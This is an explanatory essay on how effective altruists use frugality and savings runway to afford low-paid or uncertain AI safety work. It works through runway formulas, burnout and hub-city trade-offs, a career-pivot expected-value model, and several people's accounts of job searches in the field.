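# Living cheaply to keep the freedom to take low-paid or risky AI safety work

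## The advice and the arithmetic behind it

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then act on the answer. One of its main causes is AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Many people in the movement take career advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with over 50 staff that publishes research, runs a job board and advises people one to one. More than 3,000 readers have told the organisation that they changed career path because of its advice, according to the *Introduction* to its career guide.

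Those readers broadly choose between earning to give and direct work. Earning to give, as 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* explains it, means taking a better-paid job than they otherwise would and donating much of the extra, typically 20 to 50% of their salary. Direct work means tackling the problem themselves, and in AI safety it has often paid little or nothing at first. A programmer may need months of unpaid study before being hired to do research. An independent researcher may live on a series of short grants. Founders of new organisations tend to keep their own salaries low, and a government or nonprofit post may pay half of what a technology company would. For more than a decade, people in the movement have advised one another to spend little and save so that they can accept this kind of work when it turns up.

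The advice uses two terms from start-ups. A person's runway is the number of months they could live without pay from work, given their savings, other income, spending and help from family or friends. Their burn rate is what they spend per month or year, whether or not they have a job. Claims about how much runway people need rest mostly on argument and personal stories, and are less certain than the arithmetic for how many months of runway lower spending adds.

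### From giving more to being free to leave

People in the movement first took up frugality as a way to give more. In *Living Frugally So We Can Give Away More* (2010), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in the Boston area, published the budget he shared with his wife, Julia Wise. On a joint income of about $95,000, they lived on $25,000, donated $40,000, saved $10,000 and paid the rest in tax. They had no car or air conditioning, and each had $38 a week in personal spending money. Kaufman's stated purpose was giving, but the same budget could have funded a lot of free time. The $50,000 they donated or saved each year would have covered about two more years of their living expenses, though the extra tax they would have owed without the donations would have reduced that.

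An emphasis on earning more then mostly replaced frugality, as Kaufman recalls in *Spending on Ourselves* (2025). His own pay shows why. It rose from $106,000 in 2025 dollars at the time of that budget to $301,000 in his first full calendar year at Google, according to his comment on James Brobin's *EAs Should Promote Frugality More* (2025). He was soon donating more than he had once earned. By comparison, cutting one's own hair, Brobin's example of frugality, saves about $10,000 over fifty years.

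Kaufman dates the turn towards directly useful work to late 2015 and says it sped up in 2021. By then money was plentiful enough that a much-discussed forum post, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, warned that outsiders found the movement's spending self-serving. In 2022 markets fell, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, turned out to be a fraud. By April 2025 Kaufman saw people thinking about frugality again, this time because funding goes further when the people living on it need less.

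### How many months

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued for saving in *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* (2015), just as the turn to direct work began. He had noticed people in the community with little runway who were not saving, because they donated a lot or worked for very low wages, and he told them to donate less until they had enough. His definition of runway includes cash, assets a person could sell, income from sources other than work, and help they could call on. Someone with $10,000 who lives on $1,000 a month has 10 months of runway. If they could quickly and comfortably move in with their parents and cut their spending by $500 a month, they have 20.

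Todd gave two reasons to build runway. The first was insurance against illness, depression, a sick relative or a lost job. Personal finance experts often suggest saving three to six months' income, but Todd thought the right amount depended on how long a person would take to find work again. (The average spell of unemployment in the United States in July 2015 was over seven months.) The second reason was to have more options. One person Todd knew wrote freelance articles for several years without covering their living expenses, and made connections that led to a job in journalism. Another took a year off from software engineering to read about artificial intelligence, then moved into academic research on it. Todd wrote that people can seldom find someone to pay for such a period or borrow the money easily. Both stories ended well, so they show that runway can help someone start a new career,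 but not how often it does.

Todd thought it reasonable for most people to have 12 to 18 months of savings, both as insurance and to keep their options open. Todd also advised savers to keep donating something to maintain the habit. The recommendation has since become a little more modest. *All the evidence-based advice we found on how to be more successful* (Todd, 2025) recommends saving enough for at least six months and ideally 12, and cutting donations to 1% of income until the first six months are saved.

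The forum writer Raemon thought the advice to save needed more emphasis and the recommended amount was too low. *Earning to Save (Give 1%, Save 10%)* (Raemon, 2018) proposed that everyone who joins the movement should by default give about 1% of disposable income, save at least 10% of net income, and leave larger donations until later. The target was enough savings to live comfortably for 12 to 36 months, because a person who is scraping by has less attention left for the work.

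That last condition changes how runway is counted. In Todd's example, $10,000 is 20 months of runway for someone who counts moving back in with their parents as an option, but only 10 months for someone who, like Raemon, doesn't. Todd's upper figure of 24 months and Raemon's lower figure of 12 can therefore represent the same savings.

Raemon admitted to having no clear set of numbers behind the target and relied on experience, much of it personal. After quitting a job with about six months of runway, Raemon turned out to need 18 months and was homeless for a while. A commenter who had left a full-time job to freelance had so little saved that they had to take badly paid assignments, when they would rather have paid themselves to think for a couple of months. In a later review of the post, Raemon still held that six months was too little for most people, but was unsure whether the right number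 was nearer 12 or 36. More recently, Raemon has suggested three years or more to people who want to quit a job and work on AI, with at least two years for the work and one for finding a new source of money.

Most of the objections concerned donations. The movement's best-known norm is giving 10% of income, which the organisation Giving What We Can invites people to pledge for their working lives. One commenter pointed out that the average American gives roughly 2%, so a movement whose members gave 1% would look odd to outsiders, and that many people had joined because frugal donors inspired them. Another had given about 8% of a £20,000 salary while living in a tiny room in London. A third budgeted for life in New York on $55,000 a year, with $1,130 a month for rent and utilities and $920 left over to donate and save. The same commenter doubted that excessive generosity was common, since the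 median donation among people earning over $10,000 in the movement's 2017 survey was 4.28% of income.

Raemon replied that a default also has to suit people who earn $26,000 or have student debt, and that a year of runway matters more than starting to give heavily early on. The survey figure is evidence against the idea that the typical member gives too much, but it is less relevant to the enthusiastic minority Todd and Raemon had in mind, such as the commenter who felt pressed to donate 10% of a $10,000 income while living in an expensive city, and did. Another reader reconciled giving with saving by setting aside 10% for donation but keeping it in the bank as a reserve until their savings were large enough to give it away.

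In *Having a savings target seems important. (Not financial advice.)*, Trevor Levin observed that people in the movement sometimes rule out jobs because of low salaries, and that people on high salaries could save for such jobs but by default do not. Levin suggests calculating the cost of the likeliest scenario, such as three years in a public-sector job at half one's present salary, or one year of paying for one's own project. The savings target is that amount plus an ordinary emergency fund of three to six months' expenses. Once people reach it, they can stop worrying, donate more and be ready to move into such work. Without a definite figure, their sense of what is enough can drift upwards. A commenter described friends in the San Francisco Bay Area who seemed to want around $10 million before they would think about giving.

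### Turning spending into months

Three formulas cover these cases. They leave out interest and inflation and assume steady pay. The first is Todd's definition written as a sum:

*Runway in months = savings ÷ (monthly spending − monthly non-work income)*

The next gives the time a person must work to build that runway, where N is the number of months they want:

*Months of saving = N × monthly spending ÷ (monthly take-home pay − monthly spending)*

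Someone who brings home $5,000 a month and spends $3,000 saves $2,000 a month, so it takes them 18 months to save the $36,000 they need for a year off. If they spend $2,000 a month instead, they save $3,000 a month and need only $24,000, which takes 8 months.

Cutting spending both shrinks the sum to be saved and speeds up the saving, because spending appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. If the same person lives on $2,000 a month while saving but goes back to $3,000 during the year off, they still need $36,000, but faster saving gets them there in 12 months instead of 18. Keeping to $2,000 during the year off as well reduces the time to 8 months. A pay rise only speeds up the saving. To get from 18 months to 8 without changing their spending, this person would need another $2,500 a month after tax, compared with a spending cut of $1,000 a month.

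Levin's low-paid job needs a third formula, since the savings only have to fill a gap:

*Savings needed = (monthly spending − monthly pay) × months in the job*

Suppose the new job pays $2,500 a month after tax and lasts three years. Someone who spends $3,500 a month needs $36,000 in savings to cover the gap, while someone who spends $3,000 needs only $18,000. Cutting spending by one seventh halves the savings needed because the new wage already covers most of the spending. Either person would need more savings for a single year with no pay at the same standard of living. The table applies the formulas to a person who takes home $5,000 a month now.

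| Monthly spending | Cost of one year without pay | Months of saving for it | Savings for three years at $2,500 a month | Months of saving for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $48,000 | 48 | $54,000 | 54 |
| $3,500 | $42,000 | 28 | $36,000 | 24 |
| $3,000 | $36,000 | 18 | $18,000 | 9 |
| $2,500 | $30,000 | 12 | $0 | 0 |
| $2,000 | $24,000 | 8 | $0 | 0 |

The table shows that cutting spending helps the highest spenders most. Reducing monthly spending from $4,000 to $3,500 takes 20 months off the work needed to fund a year off, while going from $2,500 to $2,000 takes off four. By this measure, people who already live cheaply have little to gain from further cuts, and Levin thought most people in effective altruism were already fairly thrifty. This also fits Todd's advice to look for one or two large savings, usually rent, and ignore the small ones.

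By the same sums, "give 1%, save 10%" builds runway slowly. Someone who saves 10% of take-home pay and spends the rest works nine months for each month of runway, so 12 months of runway would take nine years and 36 months would take 27. Raemon wrote "at least" 10% and described the numbers as somewhat arbitrary, but anyone who wants a year of runway within two or three years has to save far more than 10%.

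Donations slow the saving too. For the person who takes home $5,000 and spends $3,000, giving away 10% of take-home pay stretches the 18 months to 24. Also putting 15% into a pension, which is the conventional share and the one Todd recommends, stretches them to 48. On the New York budget, saving the whole $920 a month would build a year of runway in about 27 months, and saving half of it would take twice as long. The commenters were right that a person on an ordinary salary can both give and save, but doing both means waiting longer to leave the job.

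These figures assume that the person actually lives at the rate they wrote down. Todd's worked example shows how much that rate can matter. Stephanie, an invented software engineer who hopes to found a company, takes home $5,000 a month, spends $2,000 and has saved $8,000, enough for four months. She thinks that if she lost her job, she could save $700 a month by renting out her room on Airbnb and moving in with her partner, and another $300 on meals, the gym and holidays. She would then spend $1,000 a month, and her savings would last eight months. She wants enough for 18 months, three to cover a job loss and 15 to test her idea and then look for work. Todd has her save another $10,000 by putting aside an extra 10% of her income for 20 months.

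At her present spending, she would need $36,000 for 18 months, which is $28,000 more than she has. Saving that at $500 a month would take 56 months. If she follows the plan and saves the $10,000, but the partner or the Airbnb guests then fall through, she can still make the smaller cuts and live on $1,700 a month. Her $18,000 would run out in the eleventh month. Raemon, who once rented out rooms on Airbnb to get by, objected to the Airbnb part of the example because hosting had taken a lot of time. A cautious reader of Todd's article would work out both numbers, treat the lower one as the emergency plan, and save towards something nearer the higher.

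### Jeff Kaufman's move from Google

Kaufman later made the kind of move the advice is meant to allow, though into biosecurity rather than AI safety. In June 2022 he left Google, where he had been earning over $700,000 a year, for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an early-stage project to detect new pandemics by sequencing genetic material in wastewater. In his 2025 comment, he credited a low burn rate with letting him go, and wrote that if the family's expenses had grown in proportion to his pay he "could easily have become trapped earning to give". At the time, Kaufman (2022), in *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, instead stressed why he wanted to move, pointing to the growth of funding in effective altruism, which made his donations matter less, and to new projects whose progress he could judge.

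The household accounts support his claim. Kaufman's *Donations* page gives a joint income of $782,000 in 2021 and $153,800 in 2023. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) compares his periodic spending updates, adjusted for inflation. Between the 2022 and 2024 updates, the family's yearly outgoings, including tax, donations and savings, fell by about $660,000. Donations fell by about $363,000, tax by $144,000 and savings by $115,000. Housing, childcare, food, medical costs and everything else together fell by only about $37,000, from roughly $155,000 to $118,000. Because the couple had given away half their income for years, they had a very large expense they could cut without changing how they lived.

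Few people could copy this directly. Kaufman had earned high pay for years, and by 2026 the couple could have paid off their house and still had about $1 million saved. He also didn't have to live on savings while he looked for a role, because the new project paid him from the start, at $72 an hour and then, according to his published pay history, $145,000 a year. In terms of the third formula, the gap between his spending and pay was small enough that he needed little runway. His low spending later let him take a voluntary pay cut of 10% and then one of 75%, which he ended in early 2026 because he wanted more say over where the money went.

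## What living cheaply costs: burnout, lost time and distance from colleagues

Kaufman praised a low burn rate in reply to Brobin, whose November 2025 post urged people in effective altruism to promote frugality more. Brobin defined frugality as managing money to have as much time as possible, but warned that people might put so much effort into saving money that they did less good, or might move away from hubs, the expensive cities such as London where many of the movement's people and organisations are. A commenter added that cutting the spending that makes life easier or more enjoyable could lead to burnout. Kaufman thought the movement should probably be moderately more frugal, but he regretted some of his own early thrift.

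### Burnout and money worries

In a comment on *Earning to Save (Give 1%, Save 10%)*, mingyuan, who had donated 10% of a $10,000 income, described being hesitant to spend money even on food after starting direct work, and being worse off for it in many ways. The commenter had also heard that some of the first Australians in the movement lived illegally in a hallway and ate out of the garbage. Constant scarcity, mingyuan thought, is stressful and leaves people less able to think critically and do their jobs well.

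The commenter deluks917, who had cited the 2017 survey's median donation of 4.28% of income, thought these cases were rare. But Huw Thomas, who wrote up the survey's donation data, based that figure on 597 people and left out incomes as low as mingyuan's because they produced absurd percentages. The figure also measures donations, not spending, and a person can donate 4% of a small salary and still skimp on meals.

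*Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) tested something close to mingyuan's claim about thinking. Shoppers at a New Jersey mall were asked how they would handle a money problem, such as a car repair costing either $150 or $1,500, and were given reasoning puzzles and a test of mental control. With the cheap repair in mind, poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well. With the expensive one, the poorer shoppers did much worse and the richer ones were unaffected. Each mall experiment had only about 100 participants. The study also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India, who are paid once a year, before and after the harvest. Their average puzzle score rose from 4.35 out of 10 before the harvest to 5.45 after it.

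Results that depend on reminding people of scarcity have mostly not held up well. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) reran 20 scarcity studies with 2.5 times the original number of participants. All 20 studies had reported significant effects, but only four replicated, and three of those were about financial or consumer decisions. The team found that scarcity had little influence on cognitive ability or well-being. They chose only studies they could run online, so their results provide little evidence about people like the farmers.

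In a larger test, *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance*, Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi (2025) showed some of their 4,280 participants phrases such as "unpaid bills" and then measured everyone's attention. The phrases didn't impair poorer people's attention more than richer people's. However, they made people think about scarcity without making them worry about their own finances. Experiments closer to the one in the mall have also had mixed results. In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, thinking about urgent financial needs lowered puzzle scores by about 8 percentage points in the Chinese province of Yunnan but had no effect in Shaanxi.

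A related idea is that scarcity narrows people's attention to whatever they are short of. Its main support was a 2012 experiment in which players of a shooting game scored more points per shot if they had fewer shots. But *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that players with few shots did no better than the others on the first three shots of each level. Players with plenty of shots had lower averages because they kept shooting when there were fewer targets left to hit.

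The best evidence that real money worries harm work comes from *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment in which 408 poor men in rural Odisha, India, made leaf plates for two weeks at a fixed rate per plate. Some received their earnings to date four days before the end, while the others received everything on the last day. About 70% of the men had debts, and two thirds said they would struggle to find four days' wages in an emergency. Those paid early used the money to repay loans and buy household essentials, often on the same day. From the next day their output was about 7% higher than the other group's, and they seemed to make fewer mistakes. The gain was nearly twice as large among the poorer men. When the researchers instead raised the rate per plate, the men worked faster but no more carefully, which suggests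 that the early payment improved their concentration and not just their motivation.

Plate-making in Odisha is very different from AI safety research, so the result may not carry over. These men were also short of cash, which is different from spending little. Someone who lives on $2,000 a month with a year's expenses in the bank has the cushion they lacked, while someone who hesitates to buy food may not. If the result does carry over, it is a reason to build savings early and to start looking for income well before they run out. It gives a person with ample savings little reason to spend more.

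Burnout can also have little to do with money. The forum post *My Model Of EA Burnout* (EA is short for effective altruism) argues that it usually comes from serving the values people think they should have while neglecting the ones they do have. The writer imagines someone who cares about comfort, novelty and beauty as well as other people's wellbeing. After learning that a catastrophe could kill everyone, this person changes career, friends and hobbies for the sake of impact, and gives up designing computer games because it doesn't save the world. Nothing they do satisfies the values that used to motivate them, and over time they become too exhausted to act. The writer, drawing partly on experience, says that recovery takes years.

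On this account, the same budget can be harmless for one person and damaging for another. Giving up restaurants is easy for someone who never much liked them, but living in a bleak room may wear down someone who cares about beauty. Many of the things Logan wants people to keep, such as reading fiction, hiking with watercolours and playing board games with friends, take more time than money. Savings can help people take that time. One commenter, a programmer, quit after paternity leave to live off savings and be with their first child, which surprised their coworkers.

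Logan's account rests on introspection. After a commenter suggested that people also burn out when they feel responsible for outcomes they have little power to change, Logan added that the account was incomplete. Another commenter had talked about burnout with about twenty people in the movement, mostly senior ones, and many said it had wrecked at least a year of their lives. That suggests a serious problem, but these conversations don't show how much of the burnout came from thrift rather than overwork or despair.

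### The value of an hour

A common complaint is that people in direct work undervalue their own time. Suppose a funder would pay $100 for an hour of someone's research. If the researcher spends that hour saving $20, the world is $80 worse off, but a researcher on a low wage may notice only the $20. Raemon similarly argued that the effort people put into keeping to a budget would probably be better spent raising their income by $20,000 or solving a problem at work. Raemon's suggested purchases included cab rides that leave time to think and write, delivered meals, a larger monitor and an assistant for odd jobs, though learning to use an assistant well took a lot of practice.

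This is less persuasive for someone living on savings. A person who spends $2,000 a month and works 40 hours a week spends about $12 of savings per hour of work. Cutting their own hair, as Brobin suggests, saves $30 every eight weeks. Even if it takes an hour longer than going to a barber, the $30 pays for about two and a half more hours of work later. At $4,000 a month, it pays for only about an hour and 20 minutes. They can also cut their hair on a day off, so it doesn't have to take time from work.

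The calculation holds only if the person will use their whole runway and work done later is worth as much as work done now. Someone with a secure salary gains no extra working time from the $30. Saving a few dollars also isn't worth losing a productive morning in the week before an important deadline. Raemon's advice suits people in either situation much better than it suits an unpaid researcher whose savings are running out.

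Kaufman now thinks it would have been really valuable for him and Wise to meet others in the movement in the UK sooner, but they didn't go until 2014, when they could add the visit to a trip for his sister's wedding. He also thinks that concentrating on spending can distract people from better ways to increase their impact. After publishing the couple's 2010 budget, he took two years to realise that he should be trying harder to earn more, and a friend then suggested Google. His pay then rose from $106,000 to $301,000. The increase was several times the couple's entire living expenses, so they couldn't have matched it by spending less.

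We can't tell whether Kaufman would have changed jobs sooner if he had thought less about spending, but his experience suggests looking for a better-paid job before trying to save money on haircuts. Brobin replied that people who could get a high-paying job should mainly pursue higher pay, and people who couldn't should mainly be frugal. Someone who has already chosen low-paid research is closer to the second group, because a large pay rise may mean giving up the research.

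### Expensive hubs and cheap cities

Thrift saves the most money on housing, but cheaper housing is also the economy most likely to separate people from their colleagues. Several people had urged the forum writer matthes to move to the San Francisco Bay Area. In July 2026 matthes argued against doing so in *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*. matthes had recently bought a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield, in the north of England, for £70,000. The flat is within walking distance of the station, and London is about two hours away by train. Housing in London costs roughly three to six times as much. matthes likes London about 50% more than Sheffield, but not enough to pay the difference in price. Like Todd, matthes thinks spare money gives people more freedom in their careers.

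matthes believes that most people overestimate what they gain from a hub, especially after the first one to three months. Many of matthes's friends in hubs work from home most days, go to two or fewer of the movement's events a month and barely talk to anyone in shared offices. The post makes exceptions for people early in their careers, people whose team works in one place and people who lose motivation without others around them. One reply pointed out that two events a month is still a lot over a year, and another doubted that many people have jobs they can do from anywhere. Policy work, for instance, usually has to happen in a capital.

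Some people who had left hubs missed them. One commenter had spent six months in Oxford and four years in London before moving home to Melbourne, and suspected that their impact had dropped a lot. They still went to conferences once or twice a year, but these didn't replace the deeper connections and chance conversations of a hub. They noted that Sheffield at least shares a country and a time zone with many of the movement's employers. Under Brobin's post, a commenter based in Texas said they could rent a three-bedroom house on the water for about the price of a 300-square-foot basement in a hub, and that the state tax they saved covered their living expenses. But when they stopped travelling to hubs for work, they felt disconnected and missed important projects they could have helped with. They later moved back and thought it worth the cost.

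These are all personal impressions, and nobody in either discussion had measured how much a hub adds, though one commenter gave a figure for the extra cost. They were spending a few months in San Francisco, sleeping in a very cheap shared flat and living on beans, protein powder and office leftovers. This cost them about $1,100 a month more than living outside a hub in Europe, and more than half of the difference was membership of a shared office. The office made them much more productive, but they weren't confident the gain was worth $1,100 a month.

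Another commenter thought people should move to the boomtown for their field and that the price mattered little, because they can cut their spending by at most 100% but might increase their earnings or impact tenfold or more. The commenter called this a toy model, and the tenfold figure is only an illustration.

People can't save more than they spend, but there is no such limit on how much longer they can make their savings last. Someone who cuts their spending by 90% can live on the same savings for ten times as long. A researcher with $24,000 who spends $2,000 a month can work for a year. If they move to San Francisco and their costs rise by $1,100 a month, they will run out of money before the end of the eighth month, however useful their work has become. If a funder believes the move would make the work ten times as valuable, it should be happy to pay the extra $13,200 a year. Until someone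 does, the researcher may be right to stay away, even if the world would be better off if they moved.

Several commenters pointed out that hubs often pay better, which helps cover the higher rent. How much more someone needs to earn depends on what they are saving for. Suppose they take home $5,000 a month and spend $3,000, and moving to a hub would raise their spending to $4,100. They would need to take home $6,100 to keep saving $2,000 a month. If they also plan to spend their time off in the hub, each month of it will cost more, so they would need about $6,830 to build runway as fast as before. Their savings would last longer if they earned the money in a hub and then moved somewhere cheaper to live on it.

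Some employers pay staff who live in cheaper places less for the same job. matthes pointed out that these adjustments usually seem to be a percentage of salary, although housing costs the same whatever a person earns. If London staff got 20% more, a junior employee on £30,000 would receive an extra £6,000 and a senior one on £80,000 an extra £16,000. The extra pay might more than cover the added cost of living in London for the senior employee but fall short for the junior one.

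The commenter who went furthest in the other direction moved to Paraguay, where living costs and taxes are very low, and saved 80 to 90% of their earnings. At that rate, each month of paid work covers another four to nine months of living there. They used consulting profits to start Sentinel, a group that watches for early signs of global catastrophes, so they could begin before convincing any funder. Sentinel later raised money, but the commenter thought they might have had more impact living in the United States, if that had helped them raise more or work more closely with donors. On visits there, however, they had felt more evaluated than welcomed.

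## Whether the time bought pays off, and who can afford to try

Sentinel's founder used savings to start a new organisation, but most people who leave a job for AI safety hope an existing one will hire them, and many never get an offer. In October 2025, Dan MacKinlay published a model of this kind of career pivot to work out how good a person's chances must be to make quitting worthwhile.

### How good the chances need to be

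MacKinlay's example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about 10% of her income and has saved enough to live for six months without pay. She quits and applies for AI safety jobs as they come up. If nobody has hired her by the time her savings run out, she returns to her old job.

Suppose she applies for λ jobs a year and each application has a chance p of producing an offer. Offers then arrive at an average rate of λp a year. Each year of searching costs her c, mostly in lost pay. The new job is better than her old one by Δ a year, a figure that combines the change in her salary, the change in her donations and the good she does at work. She discounts the future at a rate δ, so getting the job is worth Δ/δ in total. If her runway is ℓ years, the expected value of the attempt is:

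*(λpΔ/δ − c) × (1 − e^(−(λp + δ)ℓ)) ÷ (λp + δ)*

The first bracket is her average gain from a year of searching, minus what the year costs. The rest is the average length of the search, after discounting, and is always positive. The attempt is therefore worth making if the first bracket is positive, which happens when p is higher than:

*cδ ÷ (λΔ)*

Suppose searching costs Alice $50,000 a year, she applies for 24 jobs a year, and a new job would be better by $50,000 a year. She uses a discount rate of one third, perhaps because she expects AI to change everything within a few years, so the improvement is worth $150,000 to her in total. To break even, she needs an average of one offer every three years, or one per 72 applications, which is a chance of about 1.4% per application. The table shows what happens if her real chance is half or double that.

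| Chance per application | Chance of an offer in six months | Expected value of a six-month attempt | Chance of an offer in a year | Expected value of a one-year attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 8% | −$11,100 | 15% | −$19,700 |
| 1.4% | 15% | $0 | 28% | $0 |
| 2.8% | 28% | $19,700 | 49% | $31,600 |

Even in the bottom row, Alice is more likely to fail than succeed, but the attempt is still worth making. A longer runway doesn't change the break-even chance. It increases the expected gain if her chances are good and the expected loss if they are poor. Living cheaply doesn't change the break-even chance much either, because most of the cost is lost pay. If Alice spends $1,000 a month less, her savings last longer, but she gives up the same salary.

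The answer also depends heavily on Δ, which is very hard to estimate. A first-year student at Penn calculated that one more AI safety researcher does as much good as $5 million a year in donations to effective charities. If Alice valued the job that highly, she would break even with a one in 7,200 chance of success per application, and almost anyone in her position should quit. But if she takes a job that another good candidate would have filled, the field doesn't gain a whole extra researcher.

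### When a longer runway improves the odds

In the model, Alice can start applying on her first day, but many people have to study first. If she needs six months of study, a six-month runway leaves her no time to apply. To break even, she would need a 5% chance of success per application with a nine-month runway, 3.4% with a year, and 2.3% with two years. Studying uses up six months of her runway whatever happens, so she needs enough time afterwards to make it worthwhile.

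Alice also needs enough jobs to apply for. In 2017 a web developer discussed the idea with several people, including an 80,000 Hours adviser, and quit to study machine learning, roughly following a curriculum that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had described on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A year later, the developer had applied to perhaps four organisations, including OpenAI, and had no offer. Too demoralised even to interview for other machine learning jobs, they went back to web development. With only four applications a year, Alice would need an 8.3% chance of success with each one.

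The developer later advised someone starting a similar year to apply for funding quickly, find people to study with and set a firm date for returning to paid work. They suggested stopping after four to six months, and certainly before 12, unless somebody was excited by the progress.

A deadline also makes sense because rejections are informative. The model treats applications as independent, but MacKinlay points out that a person who doesn't suit one job probably won't suit similar ones. Suppose Alice thinks her chance per application is equally likely to be 2.8% or zero. After a year without an offer, she should think zero is about twice as likely as 2.8%, which is a reason to stop even if she still has savings.

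More savings also improve the bet if running out of money would do serious harm, such as the homelessness Raemon went through. Alice avoids this because she can return immediately to her old job, an assumption MacKinlay admits is optimistic. If she spent another six months looking for work, she would lose a further $25,000. At the break-even chance of success, a six-month attempt fails 85% of the time, so the job search would add about $21,000 to the attempt's average cost.

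Some people's old jobs may disappear altogether. One person left cybersecurity in autumn 2022 to learn alignment research, two months before ChatGPT came out and interest in the field surged. They later feared that if AI kept improving, their previous kinds of work in software and cybersecurity wouldn't come back. If that happens, savings can pay for a longer job search, but the person will no longer have their old work to fall back on.

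### What the field gains

Alice can do a lot of good in a job without adding much, because someone else would have done the job if she hadn't applied. She adds only the difference between the good she does and the good that person would have done. MacKinlay shows that this difference depends on how talent varies among applicants.

The good that applicants would do in a job might follow an exponential distribution, with the best applicants clearly but not astronomically better than average. Hiring the best applicant instead of the runner-up would then add, on average, as much good as the average applicant would do in the job, however many people apply. With 100 applicants for one job, for example, the best would do about 5.2 times as much good as the average applicant, and the runner-up about 4.2 times. In MacKinlay's example, this difference is too small to make up for Alice's pay cut and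 lost donations.

If a few people are vastly better than everyone else, the difference grows as more people apply. The field might then benefit from many failed attempts, because it can't find those few people without them. Nobody has measured which picture is closer to the truth.

MacKinlay also argues that applicants will keep trying for longer than is good for the field. While Alice searches, the field loses her donations of $18,000 a year. In MacKinlay's model, it would be best for the field if people stopped applying once an extra applicant added less than $18,000 a year, but Alice would continue until that amount fell to about $690. In one version of the model, where talent is very uneven, the best number of applicants for the field is around 11,600, but more than 178,000 people would apply.

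This comparison exaggerates the problem. The $690 is Alice's cost for a single application, multiplied by the discount rate, while the $18,000 is a whole year of donations. Over a six-month search, she loses $25,000 and the field loses $9,000, so she has more reason to stop than the field does. The argument applies better to people who count all the good they would do in the job without subtracting what the runner-up would have done. They will overvalue the job and may keep applying for too long.

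MacKinlay suggests comparing a pivot with donating what it would cost. Alice could stay in her job and give AI safety organisations the $25,000 that a failed search would cost her. MacKinlay thinks people like her, with high pay and regular donations, should do this unless they have strong evidence that they would be exceptional. They can look for that evidence by applying for a few jobs before they quit. This advice is less relevant to people early in their careers, who give up less, and to founders, who create new jobs instead of competing for existing ones. It also assumes that the person would donate the money.

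### What happened to people who tried

There are no good figures on how many career pivots succeed, so applicants have little evidence for judging their chances. MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people apply, reach an interview and get an offer, and wants career advisers to check how well they predict their clients' success.

The person who left cybersecurity wrote that AI safety organisations usually cited 400 to 700 applications per job in their rejection emails. The average applicant's chance is therefore between 0.14% and 0.25% per application, far below the 1.4% Alice needs. At 0.25%, she would have about a 6% chance of an offer in a year, and to break even she would need the new job to be worth about $278,000 a year more than her old one. Good applicants have better odds, but people often don't know how they compare with other applicants. The writer had reached the final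 interview stage at some big labs and done temporary work for an underfunded organisation, and still couldn't tell whether to persist.

People who are encouraged to move into AI safety may still not find work in it. A software developer in Canada with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford decided in early 2023 to move into AI policy. The developer took a master's degree in international affairs, partly funded by scholarships, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, and sent research summaries to a senior civil servant. After a government internship, the developer applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and to every company that had vacancies and links to the *International AI Safety Report*, but was offered no interviews.

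In a 2026 account of what went wrong, the developer wrote that PhD students and officials had kept telling them how qualified they sounded. The developer now thinks they should have checked how many jobs existed before training for one, and found a better way to show employers what they could do. They had little experience of policy work, and after a year of searching they no longer had the energy to continue, but they don't expect to regret trying.

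A freelance web designer made a similar attempt in the first half of 2026. They treated their paid work as a side project while redesigning websites for two AI safety groups for free. They also took courses, went to a conference and followed the advice of two career services. By June they had promising leads but no confirmed paid work in the field. They thought the process took too much effort for people who weren't researchers or policy specialists. One commenter attributed the difficulty to too many applicants and too little money.

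This problem had already come up in the 2018 discussion of Raemon's post. deluks917 wrote that everyone they knew in their community who had sought a high-impact job had failed, except people talented enough to be in the top half of a class at Oxford. Some had completed work samples or internships and still hadn't been hired. Raemon thought getting to know people mattered more. New projects often have no money for a proper hiring round, so founders work with people they know, and may need only someone of ordinary ability who can build a website or handle taxes. These jobs pay badly, which was part of Raemon's case for saving.

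The web designer's experience suggests that even useful work and contacts may not bring in money for months. We can't estimate a success rate from stories like these, because people who return to their old jobs may never write about the attempt.

### Trying it in spare time

People can lower the cost of trying by keeping their jobs. One researcher worked on AI safety as a hobby while employed in industry, and left only when another source of income was ready. Another suggestion is to work three or four days a week and spend the remaining time on AI safety. If Alice gave up only a fifth of her pay, her yearly cost would fall from $50,000 to $10,000, and she would break even with about a 0.3% chance of success per application instead of 1.4%. This assumes she could still submit as many applications of the same quality.

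A backend developer at a start-up tried to do AI safety research as a hobby. They talked regularly with an alignment researcher and planned to write a short article extending a published paper, but never finished it. Their job left them too tired to do much, and the paper they chose turned out not to be central to AI safety. They then negotiated a raise, kept their living costs low and saved until they could afford to quit and try research full time. They still recommend trying it as a hobby first. If that fails, they think people should save enough for at least three months off. They say six months is probably enough and see little point in saving for more than 12.

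Frugality makes the most difference to people whose jobs exhaust them, because they may have to take time off to learn whether they like the research and are any good at it. People with energy left after work can find out without spending their savings. As the backend developer pointed out, someone who fails at research as a hobby might still succeed at it full time. But they lack evidence they would want before giving up a salary.

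### Who can afford to try

How easily people can take time off varies a lot, even among those with the same pay. The person in the earlier example, who takes home $5,000 a month and spends $3,000, needs 18 months to save for a year without pay. Repaying a $30,000 student loan over ten years at 6.8% interest would add about $345 a month to their spending, so they would need 24 months. With no loan but an extra $1,000 a month in childcare, they would need 48 months. Workers whose visas depend on their employers may have to leave the country if they quit. People can safely spend most of their savings if their parents would take them in, but otherwise they have to keep some back.

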